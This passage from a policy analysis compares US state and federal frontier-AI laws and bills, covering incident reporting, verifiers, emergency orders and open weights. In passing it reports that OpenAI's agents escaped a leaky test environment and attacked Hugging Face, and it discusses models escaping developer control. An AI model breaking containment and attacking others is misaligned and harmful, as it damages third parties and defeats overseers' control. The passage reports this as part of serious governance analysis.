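Three days later, a federal magistrate judge put enforcement on hold without ruling that the law was unconstitutional. Both sides had asked for the delay, Colorado Politics' *Colorado’s unprecedented AI law can’t be enforced yet, judge rules* (2026) reported, and the state's attorney general had agreed not to enforce the law while xAI prepared its request for an injunction.

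Colorado's legislators then replaced the law themselves. Governor Jared Polis signed the new version on 14 May, and it applies from 1 January 2027. It drops the duty to prevent discrimination and mostly requires companies to tell people when AI played a part in a decision against them. Tech Times' *Colorado's AI Anti-Discrimination Law Is Dead Before It Ever Took Effect* (2026) attributes the original law's demise largely to the lawsuit and the department's intervention. They probably hastened it, but the same article reports that the state had already delayed the law twice and that a working group had spent months on a rewrite. The replacement passed by 57 votes to 6 in one chamber and 34 to 1 in the other, which suggests that few legislators still wanted the original.

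The administration therefore got much of what it wanted without winning in court. Other states may conclude that a weak or unpopular law will not survive a federal lawsuit, regardless of how a judge would have ruled.

The case has much less bearing on frontier laws. The department argued that Colorado's law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by pushing companies to take race and sex into account, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026). That argument does not obviously apply to a law about cyberattacks and bioweapons. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* points out that the department's complaint did not mention the law's effects on interstate commerce, although the order had listed those effects first among the task force's possible grounds.

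xAI claimed that Colorado's disclosure requirements compelled it to speak, in violation of the First Amendment, and the December order directs the commerce secretary to look for state laws that do this. A frontier developer could make the same argument against a requirement to publish its safety plans. Courts generally give governments more freedom to make companies disclose facts about a product than to make them express opinions, so the outcome might depend on how much judgement the state requires the company to express.

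Suing a state also doesn't guarantee quick relief. In September, a federal judge refused xAI a preliminary injunction against a Minnesota ban on AI tools that make fake nude images of people. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* (2026), the judge relied mainly on the company's delay in suing and the lack of irreparable harm. xAI has appealed.

### What the frontier laws require

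California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, covers developers that have trained a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. They must publish a report when they release a new model, tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, and alert the authorities within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Developers that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risk, and send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

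The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer, including for failing to follow its own framework. This partly addresses the objection that companies can abandon their promises whenever they like. A company still writes the framework and can change it, but it must publish any important change and the reasons for it within 30 days. Until then, the state can enforce the old version.

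New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, the same month as Trump's order, and later amendments brought it closer to California's law, partly by adopting the same $500 million threshold. Large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risk and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

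Illinois's SB 315 also requires incident reports and, from 2028, annual independent audits. The Accord's signatories have said companies should have outside auditors, but Illinois will require audits by law.

All three laws share the definition of a critical safety incident that probably left out most of the summer's break-ins.

California has since turned to older, broader laws. In mid-November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, under the headline *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). The office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance statutes. It alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

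Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that he was singling it out over a problem that every major laboratory has found. No court has tested the allegations yet, but the suit shows that a state can try to police accidents inside a laboratory even when the state's frontier law does not require the company to report them.

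### Fifty laws, or three?

Rep. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, warned against "falling behind China through a patchwork of fifty different state laws", MeriTalk reported. The problem is real because a developer trains a frontier model once and sells it everywhere. If one state required the developer to delete certain training data and another required it to keep the same data for inspectors, the developer could not obey both. It might also have to follow the strictest state's rule nationwide, which could mean that California legislators set policy for people in Indiana.

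California's legislators accepted a version of this argument when they wrote SB 53, which overrides new city and county rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

Still, frontier developers face far fewer than "fifty" sets of rules. Broadband Breakfast counted at least 38 states with laws on subjects such as AI transparency and bias, but most of these concern how people use AI. The laws in California, New York and Illinois closely resemble one another. Their different deadlines for reporting an incident, 15 days and 72 hours, are a nuisance, but a company can comply with both by meeting the shorter one. Start-ups, the order's main concern, are largely exempt from the heaviest duties until their revenue passes $500 million.

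Trump said at the signing that if companies needed "50 different approvals from 50 different states, you could forget it". He may have meant permits for data centres, which he had also been discussing. If he meant the frontier AI laws, he was wrong, because neither California nor New York requires developers to get approval before releasing a model.

Beyer replied that until Congress creates a real framework, it is "irresponsible not to let the states try". He added that "when the states do it, we understand what works and what doesn't work." The similarity of the state laws weakens his argument. Three states adopted the same definition of an incident, so they are testing only one approach, and all three ran into the same gap in it.

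But Congress could learn something even from one experiment. If lawmakers had copied California's definition into a federal statute in 2025, the whole country would have had the same gap, and Congress would have had to pass another act to close it. Illinois's audits will test something different. Beyer's case for letting states act is therefore fairly strong while no federal rule exists, but it would be weaker against a federal statute at least as strict as the state laws it replaced.

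### The three-year compromise

Obernolte and Trahan's June discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would override for three years state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. States could still regulate how people deploy and use AI, and could enforce general laws on matters such as privacy, civil rights and consumer protection.

Under the draft bill, Colorado could regulate an employer's use of a hiring tool, but California could not impose rules on how OpenAI assesses a model during training. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) cites a document from Trahan's office listing some of the laws affected. The draft would displace a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of another on marking AI-made content. It would "federalize" the frontier AI laws of California,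 New York and Illinois. The bill itself does not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it, though Trahan's office said state attorneys general could enforce the new federal standards.

The line between development and use is not always clear. A watermark helps people who see an image after a model's release, but the developer may have to build it in beforehand. Bonta's suit might raise the same problem. It relies on general laws, which the draft would preserve, but an order changing how OpenAI tests unreleased models would regulate development in practice. The word "specifically" would probably help California, but OpenAI could still contest such an order.

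In an interview with Hendrix (2026) in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, Trahan said she would accept preemption only if the federal rules replacing the state ones were as strong as Congress could make them. Without meaningful federal rules, she said, a preemption clause amounts to a moratorium. She thought a single standard made sense for the model itself, but that states should keep control where AI affects people's housing, jobs, health care or credit.

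The clause would expire in December 2029 if Congress passed the bill in 2026. Trahan called this deadline a "forcing function" and wanted to avoid a repeat of Section 230, the liability shield for websites, which Congress never had to reconsider. The deadline would give both sides a reason to negotiate again, because companies would lose their uniform rule if Congress did nothing.

Houchin backed the draft, although it would let states pass fifty different laws on the use of AI. The Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council also supported the draft. The Democratic House Commission's co-chairs rejected it on the day it appeared, saying it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, said any attempt to "tie the hands of states" in protecting workers was unacceptable.

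Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake". He said the bill would stop states from setting stricter rules than the federal one. His group had already paid for advertisements against preemption in Trahan's home state. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk, but said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

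Carson's objection is too broad if it refers to all state AI legislation, since the draft would have left most of it in place. It is much stronger for frontier models. The worst accident of the summer happened during internal testing. Such testing is part of development, so the draft would have stopped states from writing specific rules for it. Federal duties would have replaced the state ones, including a duty to manage the risks of internal use. But if the federal duties had a gap, as California's did, no state could have filled it before 2030. Illinois would also have lost its first two annual audits, in 2028 and 2029.

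### A floor instead of a ceiling

By late 2026 Trahan had moved closer to her critics' position. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she was reworking the FRONTIER Act, the part of the draft with the safety rules, so that it would preempt only state laws less stringent than its own rules. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was prepared to go ahead without him. Maloy, a Republican, also wants states to be able to add their own safeguards.

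If a federal law gave developers 72 hours to report an incident, it would override California's 15-day limit, but a state could still require a report within 24 hours. Companies would have a national minimum standard but no promise of a single rule. That may explain some of Obernolte's hesitation, since a single rule was what his side gained from the original bargain.

Judges would also have to decide which laws are less stringent. If a state set a longer deadline than federal law but required companies to report more kinds of incident, neither law would be stricter in every respect. Congress could make this easier by having judges compare the laws one duty at a time, or by letting an agency certify state laws as equivalent.

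ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reports that states were increasingly regulating AI six months after Trump's order. Democrats then won full control of six more state governments in November, and Lau and colleagues expect that states may move faster than Congress. The patchwork will remain mostly theoretical if the new majorities copy California, but Houchin's warning will be harder to dismiss if they each write different rules.

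## What binding rules have the critics proposed?

Several critics have tried to write a federal minimum standard that states could build on. By early December 2026, members of Congress had published at least six proposals that would bind frontier developers, and Anthropic had circulated a narrower one of its own.

- 29 September 2025: Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, under which the Energy Department would test advanced systems.
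- 4 June 2026: Obernolte and Trahan released the Great American AI Act, the 269-page discussion draft.
- 23 July 2026: They introduced a revised version of its safety rules as the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists four other sponsors, two from each party.
- 16 October 2026: *Politico* published a leaked bill, the AEGIS Act, that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers.
- 10 November 2026: Gottheimer and Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act.
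- 19 November 2026: Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy released the outline of their SAFE AI Act. A discussion draft followed about two weeks later.
- 3 December 2026: Sen. Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act, according to Targeted News Service.

By then Trahan had also revised the FRONTIER Act, and Obernolte's name was not on the revision. Hashim and colleagues compared it with SAFE and MONITOR and found that all three have the same basic structure. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee the evaluation of advanced models, and each would let the government block dangerous ones. Trahan's revision is the least prescriptive of the three because it sets no binding federal safety standards.

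### Which developers the bills cover

The June draft placed its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), has three tiers. The lowest covers companies that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, the measure California uses. A company becomes a "large" developer if, over the past 36 months, it and its affiliates had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a "very large" developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion.

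Each tier carries the duties of the tiers below it. Every frontier developer must publish a report on a new model and tell the government about critical safety incidents. A large developer must also register, publish a safety plan, follow it and hire an auditor every year. A very large developer must also undergo continuous assessment by a licensed private verifier. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, puts about five companies in the top tier.

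A developer moves up a tier only if it passes both the revenue test and the spending test. A laboratory that raised $20 billion from investors, spent it all on training and sold nothing would therefore stay in the lowest tier, however dangerous its model. Anthropic's proposal avoids this gap. The framework behind its bill covers a company with very large models if either its annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

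The FRONTIER Act also lets the new under secretary of commerce for AI security raise the thresholds but not lower them. That looks like a mistake, because the bill tells the under secretary to take account of more efficient algorithms, which let developers get the same abilities from less computing. If a model trained with a tenth of the computing in today's threshold became dangerous, Congress would have to amend the law to cover it.

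### Who would test a model, and when

Hawley and Blumenthal, Gottheimer and Lawler, and the sponsors of SAFE would all have the government test models itself.

Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a testing programme. Developers could not put a system on the market until the system met the bill's safety criteria, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). The tests would include red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find its flaws. The programme is also meant to inform regulation by giving Congress "empirical data, lessons, and insights", according to the bill's text in ETO AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). Within 360 days, the department would have to recommend a lasting form of oversight. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation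 Act*, by MIRI, a research institute that studies the dangers of superintelligence, lists licensing and a new agency among the options.

The American AI Security Act would have the NSA review covered AI models for abilities that could enable serious cyber threats or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would have to submit each model before its first release, and again before deploying a substantially modified version. MeriTalk reports that developers would also have to supply information on the model's training, safety tests and planned deployment. The NSA would have 30 days for its review, with a possible extension of 30 more.

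SAFE would start testing earlier. Government evaluators working inside the companies would test a model before the company deployed it internally and again before anyone outside received it. Of the bills that rely on government testers, SAFE is the best suited to the dangers of the summer, because the worst incident involved a prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release.

The FRONTIER Act, MONITOR and AEGIS rely on private evaluators instead. Schiff had called for "truly independent monitors" inside the companies in September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026). A month later he said voluntary safeguards could not work because of "too much profit motive, too much of a collective action problem" (quoted in MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*). By "collective action problem" he meant that a careful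 company may fall behind a careless one.

The July FRONTIER text contains two kinds of outside check. An auditor checks each year whether a large developer followed its own safety plan, and a licensed verifier assesses whether a very large developer's plan and safeguards are good enough. A developer that fully followed a weak plan would pass the audit but should fail the verifier's assessment.

"Good enough" means that a developer has reduced catastrophic risk until a model's anticipated benefits outweigh it. If a company expects its model to cure several diseases, a verifier could accept a risk that would be intolerable in a model that writes advertisements. That may be sensible, but there is no agreed way to weigh cures against a small chance of disaster, so verifiers could reach different decisions about the same risk. They would also depend on the company for most of the information about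 benefits. SAFE would have the government make this judgement by setting the safety standards, but the judgement would be just as difficult.

### What the FRONTIER Act would have changed last summer

The July text would close much of the gap in the state laws' incident-reporting rules. A developer would have to report any "loss of control" of a frontier model, whether or not it caused injury, and state whether the incident involved internal use. The developer would have 72 hours from when it had facts supporting a reasonable belief that such an incident had occurred.

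OpenAI traced the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents on 20 July, so it would have had to report by 23 July. It announced its responsibility on the 21st, so this duty alone would have made little difference. The bill would have helped more if agents reaching the internet in late May had counted as a loss of control, because officials would then have heard about it more than a month before the attack. But the bill doesn't define "loss of control", and OpenAI's lawyers could have argued that a leaky test environment didn't qualify. A short definition would help, perhaps one that covers any model that gets out of its test environment.

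Large developers would also have to send the government a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months, and the verifiers would assess internal use too. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticizes the bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations. That slightly overstates the problem, because anyone, including an employee, could confidentially report a critical safety incident. But the under secretary would have to read only the developers' reports, not the public's. And an employee who knew that the company was ignoring its safety plan could not use this channel if no incident had occurred yet.

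### Who could stop a model

MONITOR would be a licensing law, requiring a developer to persuade the regulator to approve an advanced model before its release. Under SAFE, the commerce secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. In their outline, published by the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, the sponsors also promise "targeted emergency authority" for serious and immediate dangers.

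SAFE would regulate earlier stages of development than the other bills. Under it, CAISI could require a company to limit how fast its models' capabilities grow, or the resources that go into them, and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues note that this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research, in which models develop their successors without people. A regulator with that power could slow the whole field, so the standards for using it would be important.

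The FRONTIER Act would not restrict model releases except in an emergency. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the commerce secretary could respond to an "imminent catastrophic risk" with an order covering a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and would expire after 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only with a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to federal court in Washington.

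Anthropic had almost none of this in June. Lutnick's letter gave no factual basis for the restrictions and did not say how the company could get them lifted. An order under the FRONTIER Act would have to describe the danger, state the conditions for ending the restriction and identify any fix that would remove the risk. The bill would also make these orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. But Lutnick cited the danger that foreign military intelligence would obtain the models, so a future secretary might use export controls again by giving a similar reason.

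The word "imminent" may not limit the secretary much. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material *risk* of mass casualties or of more than $1 billion in damage. Such a risk is arguably "present" as soon as the model exists, even if the disaster is years away. A judge would probably look for something more urgent, but Congress could avoid the dispute by defining the term more carefully.

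AEGIS gives the government the least power. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model, and all other federal agencies would lose any power to suspend one. The judge could act only on a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. Baker Botts observes that no recently disclosed incident has caused harm on that scale. The department might still have been able to obtain an order, since the test is based on the harm a model might do next.

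Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects most strongly to the instructions to the judge. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, pointed out that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model alone. A judge would surely consider that harm anyway, but a one-sided instruction still favours the developer. The department could also never set safety standards for models or evaluators.

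Anthropic's caution is understandable, because it lost its two newest products overnight. Requiring an official to go to a judge first would prevent them from settling a political score, at least for a while, but it would also delay action in an emergency. In such cases, the FRONTIER Act would let the secretary act first and justify the order afterwards. This seems better for a danger that unfolds within hours, provided the hearing is quick.

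Hashim also says AEGIS has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and automated research. After the leak, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the company would revise the draft's language on state law. On 30 November Amodei published a more demanding outline, which included risk assessments before training or internal use, and government authority to block models that fail independent tests. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) adds that he suggested companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Anthropic is therefore prepared to accept more than the leaked AEGIS draft contains, although an outline on a blog is less binding than even a draft bill.

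### The texts side by side

The FRONTIER row gives the July version. A dash marks a detail that the cited accounts of a text leave out.

| Text | Covers | Who tests, and when | Who can stop a model, and on what ground | Penalties | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hawley–Blumenthal** | Developers of advanced systems | Energy Department, before release | No release until the system meets the safety criteria | At least $1 million a day | Testing programme within 90 days |
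| **Great American AI Act** (draft) | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, for the main duties | Licensed private verifiers, continuously, with reports at least twice a year | A court, if a verifier finds a product too dangerous and a state or federal attorney general asks | Up to $1 million per violation per day | — |
| **FRONTIER Act** | Three tiers, by computing power, revenue and spending | Private auditors yearly (large developers); licensed verifiers continuously, including internal use (very large) | Commerce secretary, for imminent catastrophic risk | Up to $1 million per violation per day; up to $10 million for breaching an emergency order; criminal penalties if wilful | Safety plans and audits after one year; verifiers one year after the first suitable licence |
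| **American AI Security Act** | Developers of "covered foundation models" | NSA, for 30 days plus a possible 30, before release or major changes | The developer must generally adopt the NSA's recommendations first, unless the government misses its deadline | — | — |
| **SAFE AI Act** (draft) | Frontier developers | Government evaluators inside companies, before internal or outside use | Commerce secretary, for unacceptable danger | Civil penalties; liability for a model's unintended actions against others | Emergency orders almost at once; most other duties after 18 months |
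| **MONITOR Act** | Developers of advanced models | Private verifiers, as part of approval | The government, by withholding approval to release | — | — |
| **AEGIS Act** (Anthropic's draft) | Developers of very large models with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending a year | Registered outside evaluators, regularly | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request, for a near-term risk to more than 50 people or of over $1 billion in damage | — | — |

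The fine in Hawley and Blumenthal's bill is a minimum, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), while the FRONTIER Act's fines are maximums. A company earning $30 billion a year takes in about $82 million a day, so it might well profit from keeping a model on sale despite a fine of $1 million a day. Defying an emergency order would cost the same company up to $10 million a day, and executives who did so wilfully could face prosecution, which is probably the greater deterrent.

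Hashim and colleagues call SAFE's 18-month wait its "biggest problem". The FRONTIER Act's assessments by verifiers might take just as long to become compulsory. The under secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and a very large developer would not have to hire a verifier until a year after the first suitable licence was issued. If the rules took the full 180 days, assessments could become compulsory no sooner than about 18 months after the president signed the bill. Some delay is unavoidable because a regulator needs time to hire staff and write rules. But Congress could require developers to report incidents within weeks of the law's passage, because reporting requires little more than an email address.

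### One model under five sets of rules

Suppose a developer called Alder earned $2 billion last year. Over the past three years, it earned $3.5 billion and spent $8 billion on AI development. Its engineers want to start using a new model on 1 March, and Alder hopes to release it to the public on 1 June. In early tests, the model broke into simulated controls for power stations. Assume at first that each proposed law is fully in force and covers the model.

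The June order has no effect on 1 March unless Alder approaches the government. Alder may offer officials up to 30 days of access to the model before release. If the NSA concludes that the model could cause blackouts, it can say so, but Alder may still release the model.

**The American AI Security Act** does not stop the engineers either, because its review comes before a release. If Alder gives the model to the NSA on 1 June, the agency has until 1 July, or 31 July with the extension. It might recommend that Alder block requests to attack industrial equipment, and Alder would generally have to do so before the launch. If the NSA misses the deadline, Alder may release the model. Alder could avoid the delay by submitting the model on 2 April, since the full 60 days would then end on 1 June.

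**The FRONTIER Act** treats Alder as a large developer, not a very large one. Alder must therefore publish a safety plan that covers decisions about internal use and report to the government on the risks of such use, but no licensed verifier assesses the company. It may release the model on 1 June if it publishes the required report at the same time. The commerce secretary can intervene at any stage if the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. But the secretary would first have to learn of the risk, and the verifiers who must refer such risks within 72 hours work only with very large developers.

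Alder's tier depends on its earlier results as well as its latest ones. If it had earned $2 billion in each of the three years, its $6 billion total would pass the top tier's revenue test. But it would still be in the middle tier with $8 billion in spending, and would move to the top tier at $10 billion.

**AEGIS** covers Alder because it earns more than $500 million a year. An outside evaluator regularly reviews the company and its models, and must tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finding an imminent risk of the listed kinds. The department can ask a judge to halt the model's internal use or its release if a blackout could cause $3 billion in damage, but the judge cannot halt either if the worst plausible attack would cause $800 million in damage and injure 40 people.

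**SAFE** is the only one of the five proposals that would require outsiders to test the model before Alder's engineers start using it. Government evaluators would test it before 1 March, and it would have to meet federal standards. They would test it again before the June release, which the commerce secretary could block if the model still seemed too dangerous.

The result would be different if the president signed SAFE on 1 January 2027, because most of its duties would not begin until around 1 July 2028. Alder could start using the model in March 2027 and release it that June without a compulsory test, and the government would have to rely on the emergency power.

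### Does the government have the staff and money?

Some of these bills would give federal testers far more work than they can do now. CAISI has about $20 million a year. The June draft would authorise $100 million a year for the centre, on top of fees from licensing verifiers, and give it special hiring powers, according to ArcaMax. The appropriations committees would still have to provide the money.

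A developer in the FRONTIER Act's top tier spends at least $10 billion on AI over three years, or about $3.3 billion a year. Even CAISI's larger budget of $100 million would be only about 3% of that. Testing a model costs much less than building one, so this comparison alone would be unfair, but testers also have to compete with these companies for engineers.

Embedding government evaluators in AI companies might cost roughly $9 million a year. This assumes six evaluators at each of five companies, at $300,000 a person in pay and overheads. Six is the number Apollo is sending to OpenAI. CAISI could not easily afford that now, but it could with $100 million. The true figure would be higher because SAFE's evaluators would need colleagues to write standards and check results, but the cost does not look prohibitive.

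Deadlines put more strain on the NSA. If five companies each submitted six new or substantially modified models a year, the agency would have to do 30 reviews. At 30 days each, two or three would be under way at once, or about five if the agency always used the extension. The NSA already judges cyber skill under the June order, but it would need help from other agencies to judge whether a model's advice on growing a pathogen would work.

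The clause that lets a developer proceed if the NSA misses its deadline protects developers from an agency that never answers. But a short-staffed NSA would let untested models through, and a later administration could weaken the law by understaffing the agency. Under a licence requirement without such a clause, understaffing would hold up every release. One remedy would be to let the government extend the deadline for a particular model by showing a judge specific evidence of danger.

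More staff also might not know what to test. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework and finds that severe-risk evaluations and outside audits depend on methods that "do not yet exist". The same criticism applies to much of what these bills would require. Testers can measure whether a model solves a set of hacking problems, but they have much more trouble showing that it will behave well in a situation nobody thought to test, as Anthropic's own auditors discovered this year.

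The FRONTIER Act deals with this partly by requiring each would-be verifier to propose its own methods and explain how it will keep them current. The under secretary would have to revoke a licence if new technology made those methods obsolete. This is more flexible than writing tests into a statute, but it relies on the Commerce Department being able to tell a good method from an obsolete one. The government would therefore need experts even if it never tested a model.

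### Can developers pay for independent judgement?

The Foundation for American Innovation supports the FRONTIER Act partly because it draws on the "greater capacity" of private specialists. Gottheimer said at a Punchbowl News event in November that outside testers do not have the capacity to replace government reviews. Both may be right. Private organisations may hire more easily, but the few that now evaluate frontier models are small, and a law requiring assessments would at first create more work than they could do. The FRONTIER Act seems to allow for this, because its time limit starts to run only when the government has licensed a verifier able to take on a client.

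The July text contains several protections against verifiers being lenient with the developers who would hire and pay them. For the annual audits, neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and a developer may not make payment depend on the result. Verifiers must disclose their funding and show that they are independent of the AI industry. They send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot negotiate the findings before officials read them. A verifier can lose its licence if models it approved turn out to lack adequate safeguards.

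These rules would stop crude arrangements, such as paying a verifier a bonus for passing a developer. They would do less to stop verifiers from being lenient in the hope of being hired again. The bill's section on verifiers does not stop a dissatisfied developer from choosing another firm, although the under secretary could restrict this by regulation. The market would also be very small. If five companies have to hire verifiers, a firm with two clients might lose half its income by offending one of them, so it would be hard to call the firm independent of the industry.

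Accounting firms have the same problem, since public companies choose and pay their own auditors. After the Enron scandal, Congress created a public board to inspect those firms, which reduced the problem but did not end it. The FRONTIER Act would have the under secretary oversee verifiers and would require the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, to report each year on the verifiers' independence.

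Congress could go further by having developers pay a fee to the government, which would then assign each of them a verifier. Developers would still bear the cost but could no longer shop around for a verifier. Officials might play favourites, so a rotation fixed in advance would be better than letting them choose.

Verifiers would also have broad immunity from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed. The only exception is for deaths or serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct, which victims would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, few firms would take the work, because a single disaster could lead to claims far beyond any insurance they could buy. But the immunity is so broad that a careless verifier would risk little more than its licence. A cap on damages would keep firms in the market and still give them a financial reason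 to be careful.

AEGIS has weaker protections. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, but they could certify themselves and would face no licensing standards. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, quoted by Hashim, predicts that they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Reputable organisations would probably resist, but a developer wanting an easy audit would need only one that did not.

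### What testers need clearance to know

Gottheimer also said that private testers lack the security clearances to replace a government review. Testers cannot tell whether a model's advice on designing a nuclear weapon is correct unless they know the correct answer, which is secret. Some of the methods that foreign intelligence services use to break into networks are also secret. An uncleared verifier could still test a model on publicly known problems, but not on the NSA's classified benchmark.

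An agency or a cleared contractor has to sponsor a person's application for a clearance, and investigators then look into the person's finances, foreign contacts and past conduct. The process can take months. Non-citizens normally do not qualify, which rules out many AI researchers. An organisation that keeps classified material on its own premises needs separate approval and secure rooms to store it in.

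The July FRONTIER text does not require verifiers to hold security clearances to be licensed, though the under secretary could add that condition. Requiring clearances of every verifier would shrink an already small market. A more practical approach would be for a national laboratory or the NSA to run the secret tests while a private verifier examines the company's safeguards, training and monitoring. Cleared staff could then tell the verifier that the model had failed without revealing the questions.

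Developers would need some cleared employees as well. If the NSA told Alder to remove an ability but could explain the reason only to people with clearance, Alder's uncleared engineers would have to fix a problem that nobody could describe to them. Embedded government evaluators under SAFE might help, because they could watch the engineers work and test each fix.

Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would publish audits and assessments with sensitive parts removed and give a reason for each removal. Officials could see the full versions, and state attorneys general who had opted in could request a review if they thought an assessment had been redacted too heavily. The Freedom of Information Act would not apply to assessments the government received, so outsiders would depend on the redacted versions. Even so, the public would learn much more than it can about a review under the June order.

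### Models that anyone can download

Most of these powers depend on a developer keeping control of its model, as it does when customers use the model through the company's servers. A developer loses that control when it releases an open-weight model, because anyone can download, run and modify the weights. As with export controls, an order could stop new downloads but not recall existing copies.

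The FRONTIER Act treats releasing a model's weights as a substantial modification if the release calls for a fresh assessment of catastrophic risk. A company that already sold access to the model would have to publish a new report before or when it released the weights. This makes sense because a filter that blocks dangerous requests is useful on a company's server, but someone who downloads the weights may be able to remove it.

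The act's emergency orders would be less useful here. An order would cover modified versions of a model and bind the developer, its successors and anyone who knowingly acted together with them. It probably would not bind an unconnected person who had already downloaded the weights and was running them alone. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill from Lieu and Moran, would require developers of advanced systems to keep a way to shut them down, WLRN reports. It has the same limit, because a switch on the developer's premises cannot turn off a copy on someone else's computer.

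For open-weight models, therefore, the important decision comes before publication. MONITOR's approval requirement, SAFE's testing and the NSA's review all come before that point, but the July FRONTIER Act might not require any outside assessment by then. A developer that trained a powerful open-weight model for $600 million, and had spent nothing else on AI in the previous three years, would stay in the lowest tier and would only have to publish a report with the weights.

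The act would be even harder to enforce against foreign models. It covers companies operating in "interstate or foreign commerce", but American officials could not readily send a verifier into Moonshot AI's offices in China or collect a fine there. Gottheimer's separate China FIREWALL Act would bar Chinese open-weight models from government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them. Private companies could still use the models, and the bill would not address criminals who download them.

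Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites a September Mozilla report that put open-weight models just over four months behind the leading closed American ones. If that estimate is about right, a review before release would give defenders a few months to repair their systems before similar abilities became freely available, but it could not keep those abilities out of circulation permanently. This supports the June order's idea of giving defenders early access to new models, and a compulsory law could keep that early access.

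The same article quotes Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, who thinks many of the companies' safety concerns are genuine but sees a conflict of interest. Strict rules on open weights would help OpenAI and Anthropic protect their expensive closed models from cheaper rivals. None of the bills described here bans open-weight models outright, but the most capable ones could become very hard to publish if assessors assume that someone will remove every safeguard. Congress could reduce the risk of favouritism by having testers measure how much danger an open model adds beyond that of models people can already download. If a new model is no better at attacking power stations than one that has been public for a year, blocking it would protect the large developers' sales but do little to protect power stations.

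## Why has Congress not passed such rules?

Defenders of the administration can fairly ask why lawmakers complain about missing rules instead of passing some. Beyer has partly conceded the point. According to MeriTalk, in early 2026 he listed climate change, immigration and Social Security among the problems Congress could not handle, and asked why it was "magically going to be able to do a good framework for AI."

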